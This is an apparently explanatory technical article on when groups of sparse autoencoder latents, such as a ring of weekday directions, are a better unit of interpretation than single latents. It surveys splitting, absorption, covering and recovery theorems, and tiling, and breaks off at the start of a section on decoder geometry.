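# Grouping sparse autoencoder features into subspaces: when a group is a better unit than a single latent

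## Background: sparse autoencoders, latents and subspaces

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts a person can inspect. These parts are called latents, and a single SAE may have anywhere from hundreds to millions of them. Researchers usually study latents one at a time. They collect the texts on which a latent is most active, label it, and may also turn it up or down to see how the model's output changes. For some concepts, though, a few latents seem to make more sense together than any one does alone, and the days of the week are the standard example.

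### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of *d* numbers for each token, called the activation vector. *d* is 768 in GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model used in much of this research. Most SAEs work on the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output.

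The separate entries of this vector rarely mean anything on their own, so researchers look for directions instead. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction φ in activation space. The projection of an activation *h* onto φ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding φ to *h* pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. The strong version of the hypothesis covers every concept, so that $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept *i* and $\alpha_i$ is the concept's strength on that token. The weak version covers only some concepts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge the hypothesis to be a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

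Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: that every representation lies along a line, and that an activation is a sparse sum of such representations. They dispute only the first, allowing each term in the sum to occupy a plane or another low-dimensional subspace. Most work on groups of latents takes roughly this position.

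Superposition is the hypothesis that a model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions. A *d*-dimensional space can hold at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but many more can be nearly perpendicular, and concepts interfere little with each other as long as few are active at once. Superposition would explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated things. It remains a hypothesis for large models, and Barez and colleagues point to work showing that neurons can respond this way even when there are no more concepts than neurons.

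### How an SAE encodes and decodes

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation into a code, a list of latent strengths, and the decoder turns the code back into an activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the decoder direction of one latent, so the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is a weighted sum of decoder directions plus a constant. Training minimises

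$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the sum of the latent strengths times a constant λ, keeps the code sparse. Counting the active latents would be a more direct penalty, but the count has a derivative of zero almost everywhere and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Designers also fix each decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every strength, lengthen every direction to compensate, and lower its penalty without becoming any sparser.

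A toy sparse autoencoder with *d* = 2 and three latents has decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and zero decoder bias. Its encoder rows are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with biases 0, 0 and −0.1. For the activation *h* = (3, 4), the encoder computes −1, −2 and 4.9, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving the code (0, 0, 4.9). The decoder returns 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92), so the squared error is 0.01. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.49 and the total loss is 0.50.

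The code (3, 4, 0) would rebuild *h* exactly, but its penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.70. So the loss is lower for one latent that points in the direction of the activation than for two that together match it exactly. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove more generally that adding directions inside a space that a few directions already span can lower this loss.

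### Width, sparsity and the common designs

An SAE's size is measured by its width, the number of latents, and its sparsity by its L0, the average number of latents active per token. Both vary widely, even for the same activations. In a 2024 study of two small language models, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom used SAEs for GPT-2 small with widths from 768 to 49,152, and found that the number of active latents levelled off at around 30 per token as width grew. For one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2b, they could choose among SAEs with about 16,000 latents each and L0s from 22 to 445. Because a layer can have many SAEs, any claim about its latents is about the latents of one particular SAE.

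SAE designs differ mainly in the rule that selects the active latents:

- A ReLU SAE keeps every latent whose encoder output is positive and relies on the penalty for sparsity.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold, and passes the value through unchanged if it exceeds the threshold.
- A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest values on each token.
- A BatchTopK SAE, the design that *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced, spreads the same budget over a whole batch of tokens, so that a complex token can use more latents than a simple one.
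- A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries of increasing size. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains each one to reconstruct the input without the latents outside it, which puts pressure on the smallest dictionary to hold the most general latents.

### Latents and features

Much of the older literature uses "feature" both for what the SAE learns and for what the language model represents. Following the team that released the Gemma SAEs, Clarke and colleagues call a unit of the SAE a "latent" and reserve "feature" for something in the language model. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. The distinction matters a good deal for groups because a latent may match a whole feature, part of one, or nothing much.

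Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same SAE twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the latents reappear, although broader clusters of related latents may be more stable. The language model is the same in both runs, so at least some latents must reflect accidents of training rather than the model's own structure.

Feature splitting is a more orderly kind of mismatch, in which a feature that takes up one latent in a small SAE may take up several in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with two latents for "begins with the letter L", one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. They regard splits like this as mostly harmless, since both latents are easy to find and label. To detect a split, they train a simple classifier on the best *k* latents and then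 on the best *k* + 1. A large jump in accuracy suggests that the extra latent represents another part of the same feature.

Absorption is harder to spot. In an SAE for an early layer of Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that looked like a good detector of words beginning with S, but it did not fire on the token "short". Instead, a latent for variants of the word "short" fired, and its decoder direction contained a small component of the "begins with S" direction. The "short" latent was about a fifth as aligned with that direction as the main latent, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the direction. When they removed this component, ablating the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

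The cause is the same arithmetic as in the toy example. The word "short" always begins with S, so representing the two features separately takes two active latents, and merging the general direction into the specific latent reduces that to one. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature fired only in the presence of another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was active. They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

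Both phenomena give a modest reason to interpret latents in groups, since the two L latents together cover what neither covers alone. Absorption also shows that choosing the group can be difficult. A complete group for "begins with S" has to include a latent whose obvious label is "the word short", which someone choosing latents by label would probably leave out.

### Span, rank and a ring of weekdays

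Splitting and absorption can happen even to features that are single directions. Other features may need several dimensions to begin with, and we can describe these using span and rank. The span of a set of vectors is the set of all their weighted sums. It is always a subspace, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space through the origin. The rank of the vectors is the dimension of their span, or the number of linearly independent directions among them. The three decoder directions of the toy SAE have rank 2 because the third is a weighted sum of the other two.

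Suppose a model places the seven weekdays at equal steps around a circle of radius 5, centred on the origin of a plane in activation space. Monday sits at (5, 0), Tuesday at (3.12, 3.91), and the other days follow every 51.4 degrees. (Engels and colleagues found similar but less regular rings in real models.) One number, the angle, fixes a position on the ring, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. The smallest flat space that contains the ring is the plane, so its ambient dimension is 2. The difference can be larger: a helix also has intrinsic dimension 1 but needs three ambient dimensions, and Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) note in *Structuring Sparsity* that a shape with few intrinsic dimensions may in principle spread over many ambient ones.

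The ambient dimension determines how many coordinates are needed to identify a point. On the ring of days, Tuesday and Sunday lie on either side of Monday and both have a coordinate of 3.12 along the Monday direction, so a second direction is needed to tell them apart.

An SAE might represent this ring with seven latents, one for each day. If their decoder directions all lay in the ring's plane, the matrix of those directions would have rank 2. In a trained SAE they would never lie exactly in one plane, so researchers use less strict measures such as the stable rank, which is the sum of the matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank is exactly 2 for seven evenly spaced directions in a plane and close to 1 for seven nearly identical directions.

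A group of latents in a ReLU SAE also can't reconstruct every point in its span, because latent activations are never negative. Two latents can reconstruct only points in the wedge between their directions, so a ring centred on the origin needs at least three. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses "capture" for when a small fixed set of latents spans the subspace of a shape like this ring and reconstructs every point on it, and "tiling" for when different latents cover different parts of the shape.

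### The question, and three things called a group

*SAE Latent Co-occurrence* (Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, 2024) asked whether low-dimensional subspaces mapped by co-occurring latents, meaning latents active on the same token, "ever provide a better unit of analysis (or possibly intervention)" than individual latents. It found cases where the group mattered, but most latents could still be interpreted one by one. One good example is enough to answer yes to that question, but it is harder to establish how often groups are better and for what purpose.

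Part of the difficulty is that "group" has at least three meanings in this literature.

A group can mean a set of latents that somebody picks out after training because they fire together, have similar decoder directions, or all respond to weekday names. Nothing in the training tied these latents together. They remain distinct within the group, so one can still check which of them are active.

A group can mean the subspace spanned by the decoder directions of a set of latents. This definition leaves out which latents are in the set, since any three of the seven weekday latents span the same plane as all seven. There are two ways to locate an activation in the subspace, and they can give different results. One is to project the whole activation onto the plane, which includes anything else the model stores there. The other is to add up only what the group's latents contribute to the reconstruction,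 as Engels and colleagues do when they switch off every latent outside a cluster. Clarke and colleagues instead map the latent strengths themselves. If each day activated only its own latent, at equal strength, the seven vectors of latent strengths would be equally far apart and would show no ring, even if the decoded points formed a perfect one.

Finally, "group" can mean a block of coordinates that the SAE trains as one unit. Fel and colleagues build models in which whole blocks switch on or off. The length of a block's code indicates whether the concept is present, and the code's position within the block gives the concept's value. Rotating the axes within a block leaves the reconstruction unchanged if the decoder rotates to match, so a single coordinate may have no meaning on its own. Training a block as one unit also does not guarantee that it holds one concept. *Guided Group Featurizers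 (GGF)* (2026) is motivated by this gap between what blocks could represent and what they learn. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) separately scores single latents, groups assembled after training, and trained blocks on the same artificial data. The scores differ, so a result about one kind of group does not carry over to another.

### What "better" can mean

A group might give a shorter explanation, since "a plane holds a ring of weekdays" is briefer than seven separate labels. Fel and colleagues make this idea precise by counting the bits needed to describe activations to a given accuracy. The explanation might also be more accurate, because it covers cases a single latent misses, like the S in "short". A group might better predict which tokens carry a concept or what the model will do next. It might also allow more precise control when researchers steer the model by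 changing its activations or ablate a component to see what is lost. For causal claims, Barez and colleagues list three tests: whether removing the unit removes the concept, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether its effects stay confined to the concept.

These standards can conflict. Seven latents, one labeled for each day, are hard to improve on for identifying the day named in a sentence. But a ring gives a more compact account of working out which day comes two days after Friday, because adding two days is a turn through a fixed angle. Dalili and Mahdavi report that their subspace model predicts the members of a concept family from a few coordinates more accurately than a standard SAE does at a matched budget, but reconstructs the activations less well. Larger units also have a built-in advantage on one of the causal tests and a disadvantage on another, because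 deleting a whole plane removes at least as much of the concept as deleting one line in it, and more of whatever else overlaps with the plane. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, add that searching for the unit that best matches a concept and searching for the concept that best describes a unit can give different results, so the unit that best picks out a concept may be better described by another concept.

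Whether a group looks better than single latents also depends on which single-latent edit it is compared with. Consider changing Monday to Tuesday on the ring of radius 5. Adding the Tuesday direction at strength 5 to the Monday point gives (8.12, 3.91), which is halfway between the two days in angle and 1.8 times as far from the centre as it should be. Rotating the Monday point by 51.4 degrees within the plane lands exactly on Tuesday, but so does switching the Monday latent off and the Tuesday latent on at strength 5, which doesn't require knowing about the plane. An experiment that compares rotation only with adding the Tuesday direction therefore doesn't show whether the subspace was needed.

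## Mathematical results: which features need several dimensions, and why SAEs split them

A plane in a model's activation space may represent one concept that takes two numbers to describe, such as position on the ring of weekdays, or it may contain two unrelated one-dimensional concepts. In the second case, two separate latents describe the concepts well, and grouping them adds nothing. So it helps to have a test for whether a feature needs several dimensions before asking why SAEs split such features.

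### Irreducible features

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a list of $d_f$ numbers to some inputs, and they call the feature active on those inputs. A feature that maps the token "7" to the number 7, for example, is one-dimensional and is active only on integers. Over a large body of text, the feature's values form a cloud of points in $d_f$ dimensions. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of this cloud divides its coordinates into two sets, *a* and *b*, that meet at least one of these conditions:

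- Separable: *a* and *b* are statistically independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$.
- Mixture: the cloud consists of two parts that don't overlap, and in one of them *b* is always zero.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift meets either condition.

Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of place names as an example of a separable feature, though it is probably only roughly separable, since cities cluster on continents. Their example of a mixture is a dog's breed, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time. Any normal distribution is separable, however many dimensions it has, because some rotation makes its coordinates uncorrelated, and uncorrelated coordinates of a normal distribution are independent.

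The ring of weekdays fails both conditions. On a ring of radius 5, a point whose first coordinate is 3 must have a second coordinate of 4 or −4, so the coordinates are far from independent. Rotating the ring doesn't help, because it looks much the same from every angle. A straight line meets a continuous ring in at most two points, so no sizeable part of the ring lies on a line and it isn't a mixture either. The two coordinates have zero correlation and equal variance in both an evenly spaced ring and a round normal cloud, so a method that uses only variances and correlations can't distinguish the irreducible ring from the separable cloud.

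Real activations are noisy and never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace the yes-or-no definition with two indices. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between *a* and *b* over all rotations:

$$S(f) = \min I(a; b)$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about the other, and it is zero when they are independent. The ε-mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits into a thin band around some flat slice of the space:

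$$M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \varepsilon \sqrt{E[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

Here *v* sets the direction of the band, *c* its position, and ε its thickness relative to the spread of the cloud. Confusingly, a high separability index means that the feature is hard to separate. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

Three simple clouds in a plane, without noise and with ε = 0.1, give these values:

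| Cloud | Separability index | Mixture index |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weekdays, evenly spaced on a ring | 1.95 bits | 29% |
| Two independent coordinates, spread evenly over a square | 0 bits | 11% |
| Two concepts that never occur together, each active half the time | 1 bit | 52% |

The square has the lowest mixture index of the three but is still reducible because its separability index is zero, so the definition needs both indices. The ring's mixture index is 29%, or two days out of seven, because a band can always be drawn through two points. A mixture of seven dog breeds, each with its own direction, would have a mixture index of 86%, because six of the breeds have exactly zero strength along the seventh's direction.

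Engels and colleagues apply the indices to a two-dimensional cloud by estimating the mutual information over a range of rotations and using gradient descent to find the band that holds the most points. Their weekday cluster had a higher separability index and a lower mixture index than typical clusters. This comparison sets no threshold, so the indices rank candidates but don't settle whether any given one is irreducible.

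The definition also depends on the text. The distribution *p* covers only the inputs on which the feature is active, so a feature could be irreducible in one corpus and reducible in another. If a corpus mentioned only Monday and Tuesday, the ring would shrink to two points, which lie on a line, and a single direction would be enough. The indices describe only how activations are distributed, so interventions are needed to test whether the model uses the plane as a unit in its computation.

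### How many directions it takes to cover a feature

Engels and colleagues also give an informal argument that SAEs will spread an irreducible feature over many latents. Two latents could span a two-dimensional feature, but both would have to be active to reconstruct it, since a feature that needed only one of them at a time would be a mixture. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the SAE is likely to learn many directions in the plane instead.

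Dalili and Mahdavi turn the informal argument into a theorem about counting. They model an activation as a sum of a few features, each in its own subspace, plus noise. For a single feature, they consider the points it can produce at a fixed distance *t* from the origin. The SAE can use at most *k* latents on this feature for any one input, but it can use different latents for different inputs. The covering number is the smallest number *N* of decoder directions such that every one of these points lies within ε of the span of some *k* of them. They say that a feature splits when its covering number is greater than *k*.

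For example, suppose the reachable points form a full circle in a plane and the allowed error is 5% of the radius. An SAE with one active latent per input has to approximate each point on the circle by a point on a single line through the origin. A line is close enough to every point within 2.87 degrees of it, since sin 2.87° = 0.05. Each of its two ends covers an arc of 5.73 degrees, so one line covers about 11.5 degrees and the full circle takes 32 lines. If strengths cannot be negative, as in a ReLU SAE, each latent supplies only one end of a line, and the circle takes 63 latents. Reducing the allowed error to 1% raises these numbers to 158 lines, or 315 latents without negative strengths.

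With two active latents per input, two perpendicular directions reconstruct the whole circle exactly. If strengths can't be negative, three directions are enough. Allowing two active latents instead of one therefore cuts the number of latents needed from dozens to two or three.

The theorem generalises this to a feature of dimension $d_f$. If *k* is smaller than $d_f$, then

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d_f - k)/k}$$

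where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the error. Once *k* reaches $d_f$, the formula no longer applies and $d_f$ directions give a perfect reconstruction.

The proof compares areas on a sphere. Any *k* latents span a subspace of at most *k* dimensions, and the points on the sphere within a small angle β of that subspace form a thin strip whose area is at most a constant times $\beta^{d_f-k}$. There are at most $kN^k$ ways to choose up to *k* latents from a dictionary of *N*, so the strips together cover an area of at most a constant times $N^k \beta^{d_f-k}$. They can cover a fixed patch of the sphere only if $N^k$ grows at least as fast as $(1/\beta)^{d_f-k}$. Since β is roughly ε/*t*, taking the *k*-th root gives the bound.

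The exponent falls quickly as *k* rises. For a three-dimensional feature, it is 2 with one active latent and ½ with two, so cutting the allowed error from 5% to 1% multiplies the bound by 25 in the first case and by only about 2.2 in the second. Dalili and Mahdavi say the number of directions grows exponentially with the dimension of the feature, which follows from the exponent if *k* stays fixed. But the constant *C* also changes with the dimension, so the formula is more reliable for comparing two error levels than for comparing a 3-dimensional feature with a 10-dimensional one.

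The theorem applies to a real SAE only if the feature has what Dalili and Mahdavi call local richness, meaning that the reachable points at distance *t* fill a whole patch of the sphere inside the feature's subspace. A continuous ring meets this condition, as does a short arc of one. Seven separate weekday points don't meet it, and seven latent directions, one through each day, reconstruct them perfectly with one latent active, so requiring greater accuracy never increases the number of active latents needed. The theorem therefore applies to weekdays only if the model also uses the points between the days. Engels and colleagues report some evidence for this in the language model Mistral 7B, where the weekday ring reflects a continuous notion of time.

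A helix fails for a different reason. It spans three dimensions, but it has at most two points at any given distance from its centre, so it contains no patch of a sphere. Covering it with single latents still takes many latents, but the number grows in proportion to 1/ε, as for any smooth curve of finite length, rather than 1/ε². With one active latent, the growth therefore depends on the shape's intrinsic dimension. The ambient dimension determines how many active latents are needed to avoid this growth. The theorem's formula doesn't make this distinction clear because the two dimensions differ by only one for a sphere.

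The covering number is also a worst-case measure, since every reachable point has to be within ε. An SAE minimises average error, so it may well reconstruct a rare stretch of a ring badly instead of devoting latents to it.

The most important assumption is probably the one about *k*. A typical SAE has dozens of active latents on each token, enough to use two for a plane. Covering pressure arises only when competition from the token's other features leaves a feature with fewer latents than it has dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the theorem to activations that contain several features and noise. The same bound then holds with a larger error, which includes the noise and the overlap between features. But *k* now counts all the latents active on the token, and it must be below the dimension of the one feature being considered. For a plane, that would mean one active latent on the entire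 token. An SAE with 30 active latents falls outside the extended theorem unless the feature has more than 30 dimensions.

Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that splitting makes SAEs need more data, because training has to see examples for every latent. For a feature covered by *N* lines, they prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed for each line to receive at least one, and they compare its growth with that of a number of samples sufficient to estimate the whole subspace. The number sufficient for the subspace grows as $(t/\varepsilon)^2$ whatever the dimension, while the number of lines grows at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{d_f-1}$, so the requirement for splitting grows faster from four dimensions up. For a plane, the subspace guarantee can be much larger than the lower bound for splitting. With 5% error, 95% confidence and the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 small, the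 guarantee requires about 2.1 million samples, while the lower bound for seeing all 32 lines is about 200. Estimating a plane surely takes far fewer than 2.1 million samples in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish that splitting increases the data needed for a feature as small as the weekday ring.

### Why an L1 penalty pays for redundant latents

The covering theorem describes how a small budget of active latents constrains an SAE. An SAE trained with an L1 penalty has no fixed budget and could in principle use two latents for a plane on every input. But the loss discourages this, as in the toy example in the background section, and Dalili and Mahdavi work out why.

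Suppose an activation of length 1 lies in a plane, at 45 degrees to each of two perpendicular decoder directions, so its coordinates are (0.707, 0.707). The loss is the same as in the toy example, with λ again 0.1, except that the squared error is halved. With only these two directions, the best strengths are 0.607 each. Each is 0.1 short of the true coordinate because increasing it further would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error. The reconstruction error contributes 0.010 to the loss and the penalty 0.121, for a total of 0.131.

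Adding a third latent that points along the diagonal lowers the loss by more than a quarter, even though the first two latents already span the plane. The loss is lowest when the third latent has strength 0.9 and the other two are off. The error then contributes 0.005 and the penalty 0.090, for a total of 0.095.

The penalty accounts for almost all of the difference. The absolute values of a unit vector's coordinates sum to 1 if the vector lies along a basis direction, 1.41 if it lies on the diagonal of a plane, and $\sqrt{d_f}$ if it lies on the diagonal of a $d_f$-dimensional space. An L1 penalty is therefore larger for some directions than for others, even though the directions are equivalent within the feature. A latent that points in the activation's direction removes the extra penalty.

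Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem covers every additional direction in the subspace, not only the diagonal. When all the latents in an orthonormal basis are active, the best code leaves an error of exactly λ along each coordinate. An unused latent stays unused only if its overlap with this error is at most λ. For a direction with coordinates $c_1, c_2, \dots$ in the basis, the overlap is λ times the sum of their absolute values, at least for activations with matching signs. This sum is greater than 1 for any unit vector that isn't a basis direction, so switching on the new latent lowers the loss. The result holds for activations spread evenly over a full sphere of radius *t*, with λ below $t/\sqrt{d_f}$.

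The proof guarantees only a very small improvement because it keeps the old strengths fixed and adds a little of the new latent. At the diagonal point, this gives an improvement of about 0.0009, while re-optimising all three strengths gives about 0.036, roughly forty times as much. The incentive to add a redundant latent is therefore much stronger than the theorem's formula suggests.

It also runs out quickly. Because every decoder direction has length 1, strengths that add up to *x* cannot reach further than *x* from the origin, and it follows that no dictionary, however large, can push the loss for a unit activation below λ − λ²/2, or 0.095. Averaged over all directions in the plane, with evenly spaced lines and the best possible strengths, the loss at λ = 0.1 is:

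| Lines in the plane | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 0.096 |
| No limit | 0.095 |

Going from two lines to four achieves about four-fifths of the possible improvement. A real SAE has a limited number of latents and many other features to represent, so tiling one plane finely would probably worsen its representation of the other features more than it improved the feature in that plane. The theorem covers only a single feature, so it leaves out this trade-off.

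In the idealised case where the seven weekdays sit exactly at seven points on a ring, the loss under an L1 penalty is lowest once each day has its own latent pointing at it. These latents would be easy to label, but you couldn't infer the ring from any one of them.

A separate result covers dictionaries of fixed size, which is closer to what happens during training. Dalili and Mahdavi consider an SAE that already has a perfect basis for the feature and whose spare latents are exact copies of the basis directions. They prove that this arrangement is not a local minimum, because rotating one of the copies towards the diagonal by any amount, however small, lowers the loss. Gradient descent can therefore move away from this arrangement, even though the original basis remains and is sufficient. The proof doesn't establish where gradient descent ends up.

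The analysis is also limited because it finds the best possible strengths separately for every activation and allows negative ones. A real encoder is a single matrix followed by a ReLU, so it can only do as well or worse. Dalili and Mahdavi's loss is therefore a lower bound on the loss of any SAE with the same decoder, and reducing this bound doesn't prove that a trained SAE's loss will also fall.

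The result also doesn't extend to TopK SAEs, as Dalili and Mahdavi point out. A TopK SAE has no penalty on large strengths. If it uses two of its *k* slots for a plane, a basis gives zero error, and a diagonal latent can't improve on that. But on a token with many active features, replacing two latents with one diagonal latent would free a slot for another feature. So the limit on slots may still favor splitting a plane somewhat, as in the covering theorem, but only on tokens where slots are scarce.

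### When a few latents can capture a whole shape

These results give reasons for splitting. Bhalla and colleagues ask the opposite question: under what conditions would a few latents be enough? They model an activation as a sum of points from a small number of manifolds, which are curved shapes such as rings or spheres, each within its own low-dimensional flat space. An SAE captures a manifold *M* to precision ε if there is a fixed set of latents *S*, no larger than the manifold's ambient dimension, such that

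$$\Big\| x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\, w_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } M$$

where $z_i(x)$ is the strength of latent *i* and $w_i$ its decoder direction. The important words are "fixed set". The covering theorem lets the SAE pick different latents for different points. Capture requires the same small set to work everywhere on the shape.

The recovery theorem depends on the dictionary's incoherence μ, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its decoder directions. Suppose that the manifold lies in a *k*-dimensional flat space, that some *k* latents span exactly this space, and that

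$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

If the reconstruction error on the manifold is at most λ (here an error level, not the earlier penalty), then those *k* latents capture the manifold with an error proportional to λ. For a ring, *k* is 2 and the limit is 1/3, so any two latents in the dictionary must be at least about 70.5 degrees apart. The limit is 1/5, or about 78.5 degrees, for a shape that needs three dimensions, and 1/7 for one that needs four.

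The proof starts from the fact that each point on the manifold has one exact code that uses only the *k* chosen latents. The SAE's actual code may also use other latents. Since both codes decode to nearly the same point, the difference between them must decode to nearly zero. When the codes are sparse and the decoder directions are far enough apart, this is possible only if the latents outside the chosen set have small strengths, so dropping them adds little error. The guarantee gets weaker as μ approaches its limit, because the error bound contains the factor 1/(1 − (2*k* − 1)μ). For a ring, this factor is about 1.4 when μ is 0.1, and 10 when μ is 0.3.

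The theorem has demanding conditions, including an ideal method for finding codes. Bhalla and colleagues take the decoder from a trained SAE and compute strengths with orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the latent best aligned with the activation, subtracts what the chosen latents explain, and repeats on the remainder. The SAE's own encoder may produce worse codes.

The proof also allows negative strengths. Without them, a ring centred on the origin needs three latents, one more than the definition of capture allows, and only two of the three would usually be active at any point on the ring. A ring shifted to lie entirely inside the wedge between two latents would need only those two, and both would be active at every point.

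The incoherence condition applies to the whole dictionary, so one pair of similar latents anywhere breaks it, even if their concept has nothing to do with weekdays. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped the decoder directions of a published Mistral-7B SAE by linking those with a cosine of at least 0.5, and found clusters of more than three latents. That dictionary therefore fails the condition for every shape of two or more dimensions. The SAE may still capture some shapes, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it does.

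The condition also rules out spare latents in the manifold's own subspace, so the theorem applies only to dictionaries that have exactly as many latents there as needed. Among any three lines in a plane, two must be within 60 degrees of each other, which gives a cosine of at least 0.5, above the limit of 1/3. The same holds in higher dimensions, because *k* + 1 directions in a *k*-dimensional space always include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 1/*k*.

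### Tiling, shattering and dilution

When an SAE has more latents available for a shape than the shape has ambient dimensions, it can tile the shape, using different latents for different regions instead of reusing one small set throughout. Bhalla and colleagues compare this to place cells in the brain, each of which fires when an animal is in a particular spot, so that together the cells encode the animal's position. If the SAE reconstructs every point accurately, the decoded output still contains the whole shape, though no individual latent does.

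Tiling comes in two forms. In shattering, the sets of latents active at different points hardly overlap. Each latent covers its own stretch of the ring, as in the arrangement with one latent per weekday. The number of latents depends on the size of the shape and how finely the SAE divides it, and has little to do with the ambient dimension. In dilution, several latents are active at each point and their ranges overlap heavily, but no set of latents as small as the ambient dimension accounts for the whole shape. Bhalla and colleagues say that the total number of latents in dilution is often about ten times the ambient dimension.

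To make the distinction measurable, they use the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. They record only whether each latent is on or off, and the model gives every pair of latents a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two tend to be on together once the state of all the other latents is taken into account, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent given the rest. For a group of latents *G*, the signed cohesion ρ(*G*) is the average sign of the couplings over all pairs. With a threshold τ between 0 and 1, a group is in the

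- capture regime if it has about as many latents as the ambient dimension and ρ is at least τ,
- shattering regime if it has many more latents than that and ρ is at most −τ,
- dilution regime if it has many more latents than that and ρ lies between −τ and τ.

With one latent per weekday, no two are ever on together. If every coupling is negative, ρ is −1, which is pure shattering. Suppose instead that each of the seven latents also fires on the days before and after its own, so that three are on each day. Neighbouring latents then overlap more often than chance predicts, and all other pairs less often. Couplings can differ in sign from these raw overlaps because they control for the other latents. If the signs did match, 7 of the 21 pairs would be positive and 14 negative, and ρ would be −1/3. This counts as dilution with τ at 0.5 and as shattering with τ at 0.3. The definition leaves τ open,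 so the boundary is partly a matter of choice.

Bhalla and colleagues regard dilution as the real problem for interpretation. A shattered ring is still simple to describe, because each latent has a label and strong mutual exclusion links the latents. In a diluted ring, a latent's activity doesn't reliably indicate one region of the ring or give a coordinate for the whole ring.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an SAE doesn't separate features that occur together if its latents are points, meant to mark places on a shape, and its reconstruction is a weighted average of those points. Suppose a token carries both a weekday and a month, each on a ring of radius 5, in perpendicular planes. An accurate point latent has to sit near a particular combination, such as Monday in March, so covering every pair would take 84 points instead of 7 + 12 = 19. Each of these points includes a month, so its distance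 from the weekday ring is at least 5 minus the allowed error. Latents that are directions avoid this because their contributions add up, and one can look at the weekday part without the month part.

### Why capture is possible but training may not find it

The two papers' theorems about whether SAEs can represent a ring compactly are compatible because they answer different questions. Bhalla and colleagues ask whether a good dictionary, taken as given, would capture the ring's shape. Dalili and Mahdavi allow the dictionary to change and ask which changes lower the loss. For example, two perpendicular latents for a plane satisfy the conditions of the recovery theorem if the rest of the dictionary is spread out enough, but under an L1 penalty, adding a third latent would lower the loss.

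Adding the diagonal latent from the worked example lowers the SAE's loss, but the resulting dictionary is no longer one for which the recovery theorem guarantees capture. The latent has a cosine of 0.707 with each basis direction, more than twice the theorem's limit of 1/3. Any other spare latent in the plane would also break the limit, because at least two of any three lines there are too close together to meet it. For an L1 SAE, minimizing the loss therefore works against the incoherence that the theorem requires.

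Neither paper settles whether TopK SAEs must split multidimensional features. The L1 argument doesn't apply to them, and the covering theorem applies only when the SAE has fewer latents available for a feature than the feature has dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi state that their analysis does not establish that TopK training must end in a fragmented dictionary. None of the theorems describes an actual training run, with a learned encoder, thousands of competing features and a limited number of latents. Bhalla and colleagues did find dilution in trained SAEs of several designs, including TopK, so an L1 penalty cannot be the only cause. Dalili and Mahdavi propose training blocks of latents as units, which removes the separate penalty on each coordinate within a block.

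## Methods for finding groups in a trained SAE

Training blocks of latents as units requires training a new SAE. In an existing SAE, researchers must find which latents belong together, and 16,384 latents form about 134 million pairs. They have used four signals: where the decoder directions point, how often latents fire together, whether one latent's activity depends on another's given the rest of the code, and how latents behave on a particular task. Which signal works depends on how the SAE represents the shape. For example, two latents that capture a plane have almost opposite statistics to two latents that tile neighbouring stretches of a ring.

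### Decoder geometry

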